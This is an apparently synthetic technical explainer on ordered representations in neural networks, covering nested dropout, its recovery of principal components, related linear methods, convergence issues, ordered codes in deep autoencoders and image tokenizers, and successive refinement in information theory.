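# Ordered representations, from nested dropout to truncatable embeddings

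## What it means for a representation to be ordered

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation. In an ordered representation, training makes the first few numbers usable on their own, and each later number adds information. In most networks the order is arbitrary, so the seventh number matters no more than the seven-hundredth, and a second training run would put different information in both.

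Engineers want ordered representations because they can cut them to the length they need. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) gives the example of video streaming, where the sender encodes the video once and each viewer receives as much of the code as their connection can carry. Ordering also interests researchers who study the internals of trained models, because a unit's position might help them work out what it represents.

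### Embeddings, autoencoders and principal components

An embedding is a vector of d numbers, called coordinates, that represents an input. Similar inputs usually get nearby vectors. An encoder is the function that maps an input to its vector, and a decoder maps a vector back to the same kind of data as the input. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input by minimising a reconstruction loss, normally the average squared distance between each input and the decoder's output. The vector between them, often called the code, tends to be much shorter than the input, so the pair cannot simply copy the input.

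Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same job with straight lines and is far older than neural networks. It takes data centred on zero and finds the direction along which they spread most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. It measures spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues.

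For example, the points (11, 2), (5, 10), (−11, −2) and (−5, −10) have first principal direction (0.8, 0.6), with variance 100, and second principal direction (−0.6, 0.8), with variance 25. The first direction therefore explains 80% of the total variance. A point's code consists of its dot products with the two directions. For (5, 10), these are 5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 = 10 and 5 × (−0.6) + 10 × 0.8 = 5, so the code is (10, 5). If we keep only the first number, the decoder returns 10 × (0.8, 0.6) = (8, 6), which is a squared distance of 25 from the original point. The other three points have the same error, and no other single direction gives a lower average error.

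The first q coordinates of a vector are a prefix, and truncation means keeping a prefix and discarding the rest. Truncating a PCA code to its first q coordinates leaves the smallest total squared error of any linear projection onto q directions. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, add that the best subspace of q + 1 dimensions is the best one of q dimensions with one more direction added. Lengthening a code therefore doesn't require recomputing its existing coordinates.

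PCA does not fully determine its directions or their order. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, and when two directions have equal variance, PCA cannot separate them. Any rotation of the pair works equally well, so neither comes first. *σ-PCA* (2023) calls this subspace rotational indeterminacy.

### Why an ordinary code has no order

Suppose an autoencoder has learned exactly the PCA code for the four points above, so its loss at full length is zero. If we rotate every code by 45 degrees and build the opposite rotation into the decoder, it still reconstructs each input perfectly, and the loss stays at zero. But the two coordinates now have a variance of 62.5 each, so truncating to the first one gives an average error of 62.5 instead of 25. A 90-degree rotation swaps the coordinates and raises that error to 100. The full-length reconstruction loss depends only on the final output, so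 training on it does not favor any of these codes over the others.

The argument carries over to large networks. A decoder's first step is usually to multiply the code z by a matrix W. For any rotation matrix Q, Wz = (WQᵀ)(Qz), because QᵀQ is the identity. An encoder that outputs Qz and a decoder that starts with WQᵀ therefore compute the same function as the original pair, however nonlinear the later layers are. In a linear autoencoder, Q can be any invertible matrix, so the code can be stretched and sheared as well as rotated. *PCAE* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimal solutions all have encoder QUᵀ and decoder UQ⁻¹, where the columns of U are the first d principal directions. Training therefore finds the right subspace but an arbitrary set of axes within it. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) gives a method for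 recovering the principal directions from the trained weights.

The same thing happens in practice with embedding models. Contrastive training fits an image encoder and a text encoder so that a picture and its caption have a high dot product and mismatched pairs a low one. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product, and so the loss, unchanged. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of independently trained models of this kind. The two models' vectors for the same image had a cosine similarity near zero, as unrelated vectors would. Mean-centring the vectors and applying a single rotation, the same for every image, raised the similarity to about 0.8–0.9, so much of the content was common to both models but lay on different axes.

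In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the vector passed from layer to layer can also be rotated without changing the result, as long as the next component undoes the rotation. *SliceGPT* (2024), a compression method, relies on this property. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so the method first rewrites that step. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the effect of rotation on a real model by multiplying a random rotation into all the relevant matrices. The change in loss was tiny compared with the baseline of 3.02.

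Elhage and colleagues also found that in an ordinarily trained model of 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer at times took extreme values. Nothing in the architecture requires this. They suspected Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the stored axes as special. The follow-up *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation, finding that the effect went away when a 12-million-parameter model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. These special axes are still not ranked, however, because an outlier coordinate can sit anywhere in the list.

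Hidden layers with a nonlinearity on each unit lose the rotation symmetry but keep permutation symmetry. The next layer sums the units' contributions, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so reordering the units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) illustrates. This symmetry alone makes it arbitrary which unit is first.

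### The definition

An ordered representation is one trained so that every prefix with a length in a chosen set works on its own. In the methods treated here, the order comes from the loss. Let an encoder output z = (z₁, …, z_d), let M be the set of chosen lengths, which includes the full length d, and let Lₘ be the training loss computed from the first m coordinates alone. Training minimises the weighted sum Σ wₘLₘ over all m in M, with every weight wₘ positive. If all the weight is on length d instead, the result is an ordinary autoencoder, which Rippel and colleagues call "order-free". Their method, nested dropout, draws a random length at each training step and so minimises the same kind of sum on average.

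The set of prefix lengths, M, determines how finely the coordinates are ordered. Each coordinate has its own position in the order only if there is a prefix loss at every length. With M = {2, 4, 8}, for example, no prefix ends between the third and fourth coordinates, so the loss does not distinguish them. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) describes the result as block structure, in which coordinates 1–2 come before 3–4, and 3–4 before 5–8, but the axes within each block can rotate freely.

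The definition applies to prefixes, not to single coordinates. The fifth coordinate never appears in training without the first four, so it may be useless alone, and so may a code made of coordinates 5 to 8. The definition also does not require the fifth coordinate to matter more than the sixth when each is measured separately. A prefix "works" if it does well on whatever loss was used in training.

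### Neighbours that are easy to mistake for it

A network's units can be sorted after training. *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) rotates each layer's activations in a finished language model onto principal directions, sorts these by variance, and runs the model on as many as the user wants. The bare version of this method gives some idea of what sorting alone can do. Cutting 30% of the directions raises Llama-2-7B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the WikiText-2 test text from 5.47 to 10.06. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rises more, from 6.25 to 57.19, at a 35% cut. Both models trained only at full width, and truncation alters the inputs that their later layers' weights were fitted to.

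The distinction is somewhat less clear for the full method. It calibrates the directions on activations from several widths, then adjusts one matrix per layer by least squares so that truncated inputs give nearly the full-width output. This adjustment in effect minimizes a small prefix loss. With the full method, the figure of 57.19 falls to 29.05.

Pruning removes parts of a network to reach one target size. *SliceGPT* at a 30% cut gets Llama-2-7B to a perplexity of 8.52, better than sorting alone, but it produces a separate model for each size, so a user who needs three sizes stores three models. Pruning chooses which parts to keep without ranking them, and the parts kept at a small size need not be a subset of those kept at a larger one.

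In a sparse code, only a few units are active for any given input. Such a code is also economical, but the active units differ from input to input. One image may activate units 3, 412 and 900, and another units 57 and 600. Keeping only the first hundred units would preserve one of the first image's three active units and one of the second image's two. Sparse autoencoders, discussed later as tools for interpreting language models, produce codes of this kind unless someone adds an order.

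The Rank Ordered Autoencoder is the related method that is hardest to distinguish from an ordered representation, because it does train on partial reconstructions. The method, introduced in *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (Bertens, 2016), computes the activations of all hidden units for an input, sorts them from high to low, and adds the units' contributions to the reconstruction one at a time. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors between each partial reconstruction and the input. On 7 × 7 patches of small photographs, with 169 hidden units, a few top-ranked units were enough for a close reconstruction. But an ordered representation in the sense used here has one order for all inputs, and this method sorts the units again for each input. Unit 90 may rank first for one patch and unit 12 for the next, so the first ten units differ between patches, and a receiver needs to know which units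 they are as well as their values. Bertens considers the changing order an advantage because a fixed order limits the number of ways to encode an input, but it also means that a unit's place in the layer carries no information.

### Four senses of coming first

If a unit is near the front of an ordered representation, one might conclude at least four things about it. (A unit may be a coordinate of an embedding, a neuron, or an entry in a learned dictionary.) The unit may explain a lot of variance. It may be useful for some task, meaning that the error on the task rises without it. It may be active on a large share of inputs. Or it may stand for a general concept, in the sense that "mammal" is more general than "dog" because it includes all dogs.

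People confuse these kinds of order without noticing, and the oldest confusion is treating variance as importance. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first principal component is overall size, with 78.8% of the variance, and the second is an aspect of shape, with 16.7%. The teeth seem to come from two kinds of animal, and the groups separate along the second component. Keeping a prefix of length one would therefore preserve most of the variance but lose the separation between the groups. The variance order also depends on the measuring units. Recording the tooth lengths in micrometres instead of millimetres would increase their variance a millionfold, so they would dominate the first component.

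Talukder and colleagues designed an extreme case in which the leading principal directions lie in noise. Their synthetic data have 20 classes, 50 coordinates of mostly strong noise that carry no class information, and 19 lower-variance coordinates that carry all of it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a less contrived mismatch in trained networks, where features that play equivalent roles in producing the output can explain different shares of the representation's variance.

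Every other pair can come apart as well.

| Two senses | A case where they part |
|---|---|
| Variance explained and task usefulness | Size dominates the fossil teeth, but shape separates the groups. |
| Variance explained and frequency of use | A unit with value 100 on one input in a thousand has a variance of about 10; a unit with value 1 on half of all inputs has 0.25. |
| Variance explained and semantic generality | A zebra's stripes can account for more pixel variance than anything all mammals share. |
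| Task usefulness and frequency of use | "The" turns up in nearly every email and does not help to spot fraud; "wire transfer" is rare and does. |
| Task usefulness and semantic generality | "Dog" is broader than "spaniel" and no use for telling spaniels from terriers. |
| Frequency of use and semantic generality | Family albums hold more dogs than reptiles, though "reptile" covers thousands of species. |

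Frequency and generality are the hardest pair to distinguish, because within one branch of a taxonomy they must give consistent orders. Every spaniel is a dog, so a unit that fired on all dogs would fire at least as often as one that fired on all spaniels. An order by frequency can therefore be mistaken for an order by generality unless we compare concepts across branches or hold frequency fixed.

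Training on prefixes guarantees only that short prefixes do well on the training loss, by definition. If the loss is squared reconstruction error, the first units should capture the most variance, and if it is classification error, they should be the most useful for that classification. Talukder and colleagues similarly argue that the same architecture trained with a different loss ends up with different axes. The sum of prefix losses doesn't include frequency or generality. The units might still be ordered by them if broad or common concepts lower the loss most when only a few units are available, but that depends on the data and the task.

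## Nested dropout and the recovery of principal components

In the simplest case, a linear autoencoder with squared error as its loss, training on every prefix length recovers the PCA code. The first unit learns the direction of greatest variance, the second learns the direction of next greatest variance, and so on. Rippel and colleagues proved this for nested dropout in 2014. They also applied nested dropout to deep networks, which the proof does not cover.

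### The procedure

Ordinary dropout, a method of reducing overfitting, removes a random selection of units at each training step, with an independent coin flip for each unit. Nested dropout applies only to the code, and it needs just one random draw per training example:

1. Draw a cut-off b between 1 and d, the length of the code, from a fixed probability distribution p.
2. Encode the input and set units b + 1 to d to zero.
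3. Decode the result and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that error.

Unit 1 therefore sometimes has to supply the whole reconstruction. If C_b is the average error with the first b units, then over many steps training minimises

C = p(1)C₁ + p(2)C₂ + … + p(d)C_d.

This is the weighted sum of prefix losses defined above, with probabilities as the weights. Each step computes only one of the d terms, so it takes no more computation than a step of ordinary training.

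Rippel and colleagues used a geometric distribution, p(b) = ρᵇ⁻¹(1 − ρ), which makes short prefixes the most frequent. In the streaming example, if p(b) is the share of viewers whose connection can carry b bits, C is the average distortion over all viewers.

### Why early units carry more

Let C₀ be the error when the decoder receives nothing. For centred data, this is the total variance. Let g_k = C_{k−1} − C_k be the gain from unit k, meaning the drop in error when the prefix grows from k − 1 units to k. The error at cut-off b is then C₀ − (g₁ + … + g_b). The gain g_k appears in this expression for every cut-off from k upwards, so averaging over b gives

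C = C₀ − Σ P(b ≥ k) g_k, summed over all units k.

Each gain is weighted by the probability that its unit is kept. That probability is 1 for the first unit and falls by p(k) between unit k and unit k + 1, so the same gain lowers the loss more if it comes from an earlier unit. Rippel and colleagues write the same sum in terms of information by treating the negative error as an approximate lower bound on the mutual information between input and code. Each g_k then becomes the extra information from adding unit k.

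For example, take two-dimensional data with variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, a code of two units at right angles, and a probability of ½ for each cut-off.

| Direction of the first unit | Error at b = 1 | Error at b = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main axis | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 45 degrees from it | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Minor axis | 4 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary autoencoder trains only at b = 2, where the two units together remove the full variance of 5 in both rows, so its loss is the same for both. The telescoped form gives 5 − 4 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 for the first row and 5 − 2.5 − ½ × 2.5 = 1.25 for the second. The first row's value is lower because more of its gain comes from the first unit, which has full weight, while the second unit's gain is halved.

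At an angle θ from the main axis, the average error is 0.5 + ½ × (4 − 1) × sin²θ. The same calculation works for longer codes. Suppose that a code is already the PCA code, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and we rotate units k and k + 1 into each other by an angle θ. Only the prefix that ends between them changes, so the loss rises by

p(k) × (λ_k − λ_{k+1}) × sin²θ.

To recover the principal components, nested dropout must give every cut-off a positive probability. If p(k) is zero, units k and k + 1 are always kept or dropped together, so rotating them doesn't change the loss. If p(d) is zero, the last unit is never trained. The variances of the components must also differ, as they must for PCA itself.

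### The three theorems

The theorems concern an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder, and they assume that every cut-off has a positive probability. Rippel and colleagues add that the proofs extend to an encoder with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, on its output.

By Theorem 1, every optimal solution of the nested dropout problem is also an optimal solution of the ordinary autoencoder problem. Since PCA has the lowest error of any linear code at every length, it minimises all the terms of C at once. Any other optimal solution must match it on every term, including C_d, which is the ordinary loss.

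Ordering the units therefore does not make the full-length code worse, but only because one linear code, truncated to any length, is the best code of that length. A nonlinear network may have no such code. The best two-unit code might then be a poor choice for the first two units of a ten-unit code, and the choice of p would decide which lengths get priority. In the linear case, p does not affect the optimum as long as it is positive everywhere.

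In an ordinary linear autoencoder, the code can be the PCA code multiplied by any invertible matrix T. Theorem 2 shows that with nested dropout, T must also be what Rippel and colleagues call "commutative in its truncation and inversion". This means that for every b, the top-left b × b block of T is invertible, and its inverse equals the top-left b × b block of T⁻¹. A matrix that swaps units 1 and 2 fails this test because its top-left entry is zero, and every other reordering of the units fails too.

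Theorem 3 also requires the decoder's columns to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are all at right angles to each other. The optimum is then unique, and its decoder columns are the top d eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

### What remains free

A shorter argument gives a sharper result than Theorem 2. A linear autoencoder reconstructs an input x from its first b units as (e₁·x)a₁ + … + (e_b·x)a_b, where e_k holds the encoder weights of unit k and a_k is its decoder column. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best such reconstruction is the projection of x onto the first b principal directions, and it is unique if the variances along these directions are distinct and positive.

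At an optimum, the sum must equal this projection for every b. Subtracting the equation for b − 1 from the equation for b leaves the term from unit b, (e_b·x)a_b, on one side and the component of x along the b-th principal direction u_b on the other. Unit b must therefore encode and decode exactly that component, so a_b = s·u_b and e_b = u_b/s for some nonzero number s.

That leaves only the scale of each unit free, including its sign, so T in Theorem 2 has to be diagonal. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) describes the optimal solutions in this way. Theorem 2 is correct but also allows solutions that are not optimal. For instance, let the first unit encode z₁ + z₂, the sum of the two PCA coordinates in the example above, and let the second encode z₂. The corresponding T has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which satisfy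 the theorem's condition, and a suitable decoder reconstructs the data perfectly from both units. But the first unit alone gives an error of 2 instead of 1, so the solution is not optimal. Two equations in the proof by Rippel and colleagues already exclude such cases, since one rules out nonzero entries of T above the diagonal and the other rules them out below it.

The orthonormality condition therefore plays a smaller role than Theorem 2 suggests. It sets the length of each decoder column to 1, which leaves s = 1 or s = −1. Flipping the sign of a unit and of its decoder column never changes the reconstruction, so a code of d units has 2ᵈ equally good solutions, and the optimum in Theorem 3 is unique only if we ignore signs. In two runs that both reach an optimum, each unit encodes the same thing, but a high value in one run may correspond to a low value in the other.

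The argument also holds only if all the prefixes share one decoder. With a separate decoder for each length, the second unit could encode z₂ plus any multiple of z₁, because the decoder for b = 2 could subtract that multiple. Each prefix would still contain the right information, but no unit after the first would have a definite meaning. Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed (2026), in *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks*, consider both designs and prefer the shared decoder, though their reason is that it has far fewer parameters.

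Schreiber and colleagues also tested recovery on 10,000 points from a stretched and rotated three-dimensional Gaussian. A plain linear autoencoder's first unit lined up reasonably well with the first principal direction in two of seven runs. When they added a loss for every prefix and a penalty on correlated units, all three units lined up with the principal directions in every run. In *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, Bekasov and Murray (2020) similarly matched PCA's error on three-dimensional data with an invertible linear model.

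### Late units and unit sweeping

Under the geometric distribution, unit k is kept with probability ρᵏ⁻¹. Rippel and colleagues trained a code of 100 units on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ρ = 0.9. Unit 51 is therefore kept in about 0.5% of draws, and unit 100 in about 0.003%. Whenever a unit is set to zero, its weights receive no gradient.

The problem is worse in their largest network, which had 512 units and ρ = 0.97. They trained it for two passes through 79 million images. Without some remedy, the last unit would have contributed to about 28 of the nearly 160 million reconstructions.

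Their remedy, unit sweeping, relies on the geometric distribution being memoryless. If unit k survives, a unit j places further along survives with probability ρʲ, whatever k is. With ρ = 0.9, the unit 20 places along is present in only 12% of the steps that train unit k. Distant later units therefore hardly affect unit k, so it can converge before they do. Unit sweeping freezes the units in order as each converges, and omits their gradients from then on. Among the draws that reach the unfrozen units, the cut-offs follow the same geometric distribution as before, now starting from the first unfrozen unit instead of unit 1.

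On CIFAR-10, the learned filters (the pixel patterns that the units detect) become finer from the front of the code to the back. Ordering the units by variance would produce the same progression, since coarse patterns account for most of the pixel variance in photographs. The progression therefore isn't evidence that early units represent more general concepts.

Because late units receive small gradients, a weight penalty of the same strength for every unit would outweigh the reconstruction error for late units and push their weights towards zero. Rippel and colleagues instead adjusted each unit's penalty during training to keep the penalty's gradient in a fixed ratio to the reconstruction gradient.

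Later researchers have often left out the sweep. *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026), a paper on codes for image generation, says the sweep takes too much computation for modern deep learning and cites evidence that random nested dropping produces ordered codes without it. A flatter distribution of cut-offs can also help late units. With uniform cut-offs, for example, the last of 100 units is kept in one draw in a hundred, and the linear theorems still hold.

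### Retrieval and compression

The large network, intended for image search, was trained on the 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures. The encoder reduced the 3,072 numbers in each picture to 512 units, and a threshold turned each unit into a bit that was 1 for about 20% of the pictures. Training also penalised changes in the code caused by small changes in the input.

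To search a database of such codes, Rippel and colleagues arrange them in a binary tree. Each bit of the query's code, starting with the first, selects one of two branches. When fewer than R pictures remain, the search stops and returns the last group that had at least R. Two pictures therefore count as similar if their codes begin with the same bits, whereas the usual measure, Hamming distance, counts differing bits anywhere in the code.

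With a million entries and codes of 2,048 bits, a query took 200 microseconds on average. Rippel and colleagues report that this is 15,000 times faster than comparing the query with every entry or using semantic hashing, which looks up all the codes within a few bit-flips of the query. Long codes make semantic hashing impractical. About 2.1 million codes differ from a given 2,048-bit code in exactly two bits, so checking them all takes more lookups than the database has entries.

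The tree search takes the same time however long the codes are, because it reads only their first few bits. Rippel and colleagues estimate the number of steps as log(N/R) divided by the entropy of one bit, where N is the number of entries. For a million entries, R = 32 and bits that are 1 in 20% of cases, this comes to about 21 bits. The other 2,027 bits have no effect on which pictures the search returns. The early bits also have to be reliable, because the search will miss a picture whose first bit differs from the query's even if all the other bits agree.

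The timing result is therefore strong evidence about speed but provides little evidence about the quality of the matches. For quality, Rippel and colleagues show sample searches, in which the pictures look more like the query as the group gets smaller. They acknowledge that their unsupervised codes were not competitive with the best supervised methods.

The compression experiment used a smaller autoencoder with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on CIFAR-10. Rippel and colleagues reconstructed images from the first 16, 64, 128, 256 and 1,024 bits of the code. The reconstructions improved with more bits, and at 1,024 bits they looked very similar to the originals, which take up 24,576 bits each.

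They also plotted error against code length for three alternatives. The first was the same autoencoder trained without nested dropout, with its code truncated. The second used that autoencoder too, but removed units by Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that estimates how much each unit matters from the first and second derivatives of the loss. This is the more demanding comparison at short lengths, because it puts the ordinary code's units in a sensible order after training. The third was JPEG at various quality settings. Rippel and colleagues caution that JPEG's assumptions about natural images fail at 32 × 32 pixels, so that curve does not show how a learned code would compare on images of normal size. They call ordered codes a promising approach to adjustable compression, which is a suitably modest claim for a test on such small images.

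### Other linear methods

Training a linear network to find ordered principal components was already possible in 1989, with Sanger's rule. Each unit k has a weight vector w_k and an output y_k = w_k·x. After each input x, the rule changes the weights by a small multiple of

y_k (x − y₁w₁ − y₂w₂ − … − y_k w_k).

The bracketed term in Sanger's rule is the part of the input that the first k units do not reconstruct. The first unit moves towards the first principal direction, the second towards the direction of greatest variance in the remainder, and so on. Nested dropout uses the same residuals, but its gradient for unit k adds up those of every prefix that contains the unit, as Talukder and colleagues show for a sum of prefix losses. Sanger's rule uses only the residual of the prefix that ends at unit k, so later units never influence earlier ones.

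A second approach gives the units unequal weights. Suppose that the same orthonormal directions w₁, …, w_d serve for encoding and decoding. The gain from unit k is then the variance of the data along w_k, and the telescoped loss becomes

C = total variance − Σ P(b ≥ k) × (variance along w_k).

Minimising it means maximising a weighted sum of variances whose weights decrease from the first unit to the last. The sum is greatest when the largest weight goes to the direction with the largest variance, the second-largest weight to the next direction, and so on, so the solution is the principal components in order. Optimisation researchers call a function of this form a Brockett cost, and neural-network researchers were studying weighted subspace criteria by 1992. *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders* (Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues, 2020) cites this work and notes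 that the earlier approaches needed particular network structures or special optimisation methods. In nested dropout, the decreasing weights come from the random cut-off, and ordinary gradient descent is enough.

Penalties on the weights can also remove some of the freedom in an ordinary autoencoder. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) analyses the common practice of adding the sum of all squared weights to the loss. This penalty excludes stretched and sheared versions of the code, because they need larger weights in total. But a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so the code can still rotate freely and has no order. The principal directions have to be extracted from the decoder afterwards with a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation. The penalty also explains why Plaut's method works, since Kunin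 and colleagues found that Plaut's code included it. Plaut's theorem, which had prompted their work, was retracted after they corresponded with Plaut.

Bao and colleagues give each unit a larger penalty coefficient than the one before it. The optimal weights are largest for the directions with the most variance, so the total penalty is lowest when those directions are assigned to the units with the smallest coefficients. If the largest coefficient is below the smallest variance to be learned, the optimum is the principal directions in order, with only their signs undetermined.

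Unlike nested dropout, this method makes the full-length reconstruction worse. A component with variance λ and penalty c is reconstructed at 1 − c/λ times its true size. With variances of 4 and 1 and penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, the first component is reconstructed at 97.5% of its size and the second at 50%. Smaller penalties reduce the shrinkage but weaken the ordering.

Oftadeh and colleagues propose the loss C₁ + C₂ + … + C_d. Bao and colleagues point out that this amounts to nested dropout with uniform cut-offs and no random draws, although Oftadeh and colleagues do not cite Rippel and colleagues. Full-prefix Matryoshka training uses the same sum with other losses, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) adapts nested dropout to sparse dictionaries.

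The earlier theorems describe the best solution but not whether training can get stuck elsewhere. Oftadeh and colleagues add a proof that every local minimum of their loss is global. The rotated and reordered solutions that are optimal for an ordinary autoencoder become saddle points, from which the loss can still fall. They also show how to compute all d prefix errors from the same few matrices, so the complete sum takes about as much computation as the ordinary loss. They trained 100-unit codes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then reconstructed digits from only the first ten units. The reconstructions were far better with their loss than with the ordinary one.

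### Slow convergence

Training can take very long to reach the optimum of a loss, even when that optimum is the right one. Bao and colleagues replaced the random draws in nested dropout with the exact average over cut-offs and examined how the loss curves around its optimum. It is steep in directions that rescale a component and nearly flat in directions that rotate two components into each other. The increase in loss from rotating two neighbouring components depends on the product of p(k) and the gap between their variances. The probabilities add up to 1 and the gaps add up to at most λ₁, so in a long code this product must be very small for some pairs.

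Gradient descent converges more slowly as the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, grows. For a code of d units, Bao and colleagues derive a lower bound on this number of 8λ₁(d − 1)²/(λ₁ − λ_d), which is at least 2,888 for 20 units and 78,408 for 100. The bound assumes the best choice of p, which would require knowing the variances in advance.

In their experiments, the network found the correct subspace quickly, then spent most of its training rotating the axes into place. On synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions, neither the averaged nested dropout loss nor the unequal penalties brought long codes close to the principal directions within 50,000 passes through the data. The Adam optimiser helped, but the delay still grew with the length of the code. Oftadeh and colleagues saw a similar delay with their loss. The network learned most directions quickly but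 needed many more steps for the last few, where the variances were close together.

Bao and colleagues found that the delay barely shows in the training or validation loss, so it is easy to overlook. The reconstruction error can level off while neighbouring units are still mixtures of two components. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that each unit has settled on its final component, even in a linear model, where the theory guarantees that it has one.

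For linear data, engineers can avoid the delay, because once training has found the subspace, an SVD of the short code gives the axes directly. Bao and colleagues propose an update rule, the rotation augmented gradient, which adds a small rotation to each training step. It calculates the rotation from the correlations between units and applies the opposite rotation to the decoder, so the reconstruction does not change. In their tests, this rule aligned the units much faster and worked better with long codes. However, it is not the gradient of any loss function, so engineers cannot adopt it just by adding a term to their existing loss.

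## Ordered codes from deep autoencoders, flows and image tokenizers

Nested dropout also orders the codes of deep networks. The prefix losses still reward putting the most useful information first, but unlike in a linear autoencoder, they don't determine what each unit encodes, and improving short prefixes may make the full code worse.

### One number can hold everything

A real number has infinitely many digits, so a nonlinear encoder could in principle fit a whole image into its first unit. To store 0.1234 and 0.5678 in one number, it could alternate their digits and output 0.15263748, which a decoder could separate. This works for any number of values. Every prefix loss would then be zero, and the units after the first would add no information.

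An order is therefore meaningful only if something limits how much information one unit can hold. Rounding is the most direct limit. For example, the image tokenizer FlexTok picks each unit from 64,000 possibilities, so a unit holds just under 16 bits. Noise also limits a unit, since random errors of about 0.01 wipe out everything after the first two digits.

Smoothness also helps, because ordinary networks compute continuous functions and so cannot use the digit trick exactly, though they can approximate it. Raising the first value above from 0.1999 to 0.2000 makes the combined number jump from about 0.16 to 0.25, but a continuous encoder's output cannot jump. More generally, any continuous map from a square to a line gives some pairs of different points the same code.

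### What remains of the linear result

The telescoped loss weights each unit's gain by the probability of keeping that unit. Its derivation uses only algebra, so it holds for any encoder, decoder and loss. Moving large gains to earlier units therefore lowers the loss of a deep network too.

Xu, Garg and colleagues (2021) turn this into a theorem for nonlinear networks in *Anytime Sampling for Autoregressive Models via Ordered Autoencoding*. They assume uniform cut-offs, an encoder and decoder with random outputs, and a loss that rises as the decoder assigns the input a lower probability. At the optimum, each unit adds no more information about the input than the one before it. If unit 5 added more than unit 4, swapping them would improve the prefix of length four and leave all other prefixes unchanged. The argument also requires neighbouring units to be independent given the input and the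 earlier units, which holds if the encoder adds separate noise to each unit.

The theorem is about information, and explained variance can behave differently. Suppose the data form four tight, equidistant clusters and each unit holds one bit. The best first bit splits the clusters into two pairs and removes a third of the variance. The second bit identifies the cluster within the pair and removes the other two thirds. Both bits add the same amount of information, but the second explains twice as much variance.

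This matters for the image tokenizer Semanticist. In *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say that the variance explained by its successive tokens is mathematically guaranteed to decrease. They first argue that the tokens' contributions are uncorrelated, which is true of any code if the decoder is optimal at every prefix length. They then assert without proof that training forces the variances to decrease, and nothing in this step rules out the four clusters. The contributions they measured do decrease, so the order is an experimental result rather than a guaranteed one.

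The bigger loss is that the code is no longer unique. In the linear case, a shared decoder was enough to fix what each unit encoded, up to scale. A nonlinear decoder can undo far more complicated changes to the code. Suppose the first unit separates shoes from shirts and the second records brightness. Another network could reverse the second unit's sign for shirts only. Both prefixes would contain the same information as before, so the losses could be just as low, but a high value of the second unit would now mean a bright shoe or a dark shirt. At best, then, each prefix contains the same information across training runs. The meaning of any unit after the first can differ, and even the first unit's scale can be stretched unevenly.

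### When a short description can be extended

In PCA, the best code of length two extends the best code of length one. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, study the same property for codes measured in bits, asking when a sender can stop a description at any point without having wasted any bits.

Let R(D) be the smallest number of bits per symbol that can describe long sequences from a source to within average error D. A source is successively refinable if, for any two error levels D₁ > D₂, the sender can reach D₁ with R(D₁) bits and then reach D₂ by adding only R(D₂) − R(D₁) more. Equitz and Cover prove that this is possible exactly when the best coarse reconstruction can be produced from the best fine one without looking at the source again.

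Gaussian data with squared error meet this condition. For variance σ², R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each extra bit per symbol divides the error by four. With σ² = 1, one bit leaves an error of ¼. The remainder is again Gaussian, now with variance ¼, and a second bit reduces the error to 1/16, which is also the best that a two-bit code designed from scratch can do.

Even here, the result requires long blocks of symbols. For a single Gaussian number, the best one-bit code gives the sign, and the best two-bit code adds cuts at about ±0.98. The best three-bit code has cuts at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. None of these is at ±0.98, so the three-bit code does not extend the two-bit code. A sender who wants the best three-bit description has to know in advance that three bits will be sent.

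Other sources are not successively refinable at any block length. Equitz and Cover give an example with three possible values, a rare middle one and two common outer ones, where the error is the distance between the true and reconstructed values. At one error level, the best code never uses the middle value as a reconstruction. At a certain coarser level, the best code does use it, and the sender cannot derive this coarser code from the finer one. *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) gives symmetric mixtures of Gaussians under squared error as another example. Such mixtures are a simple model of clustered data, which presumably includes photographs of distinct kinds of object.

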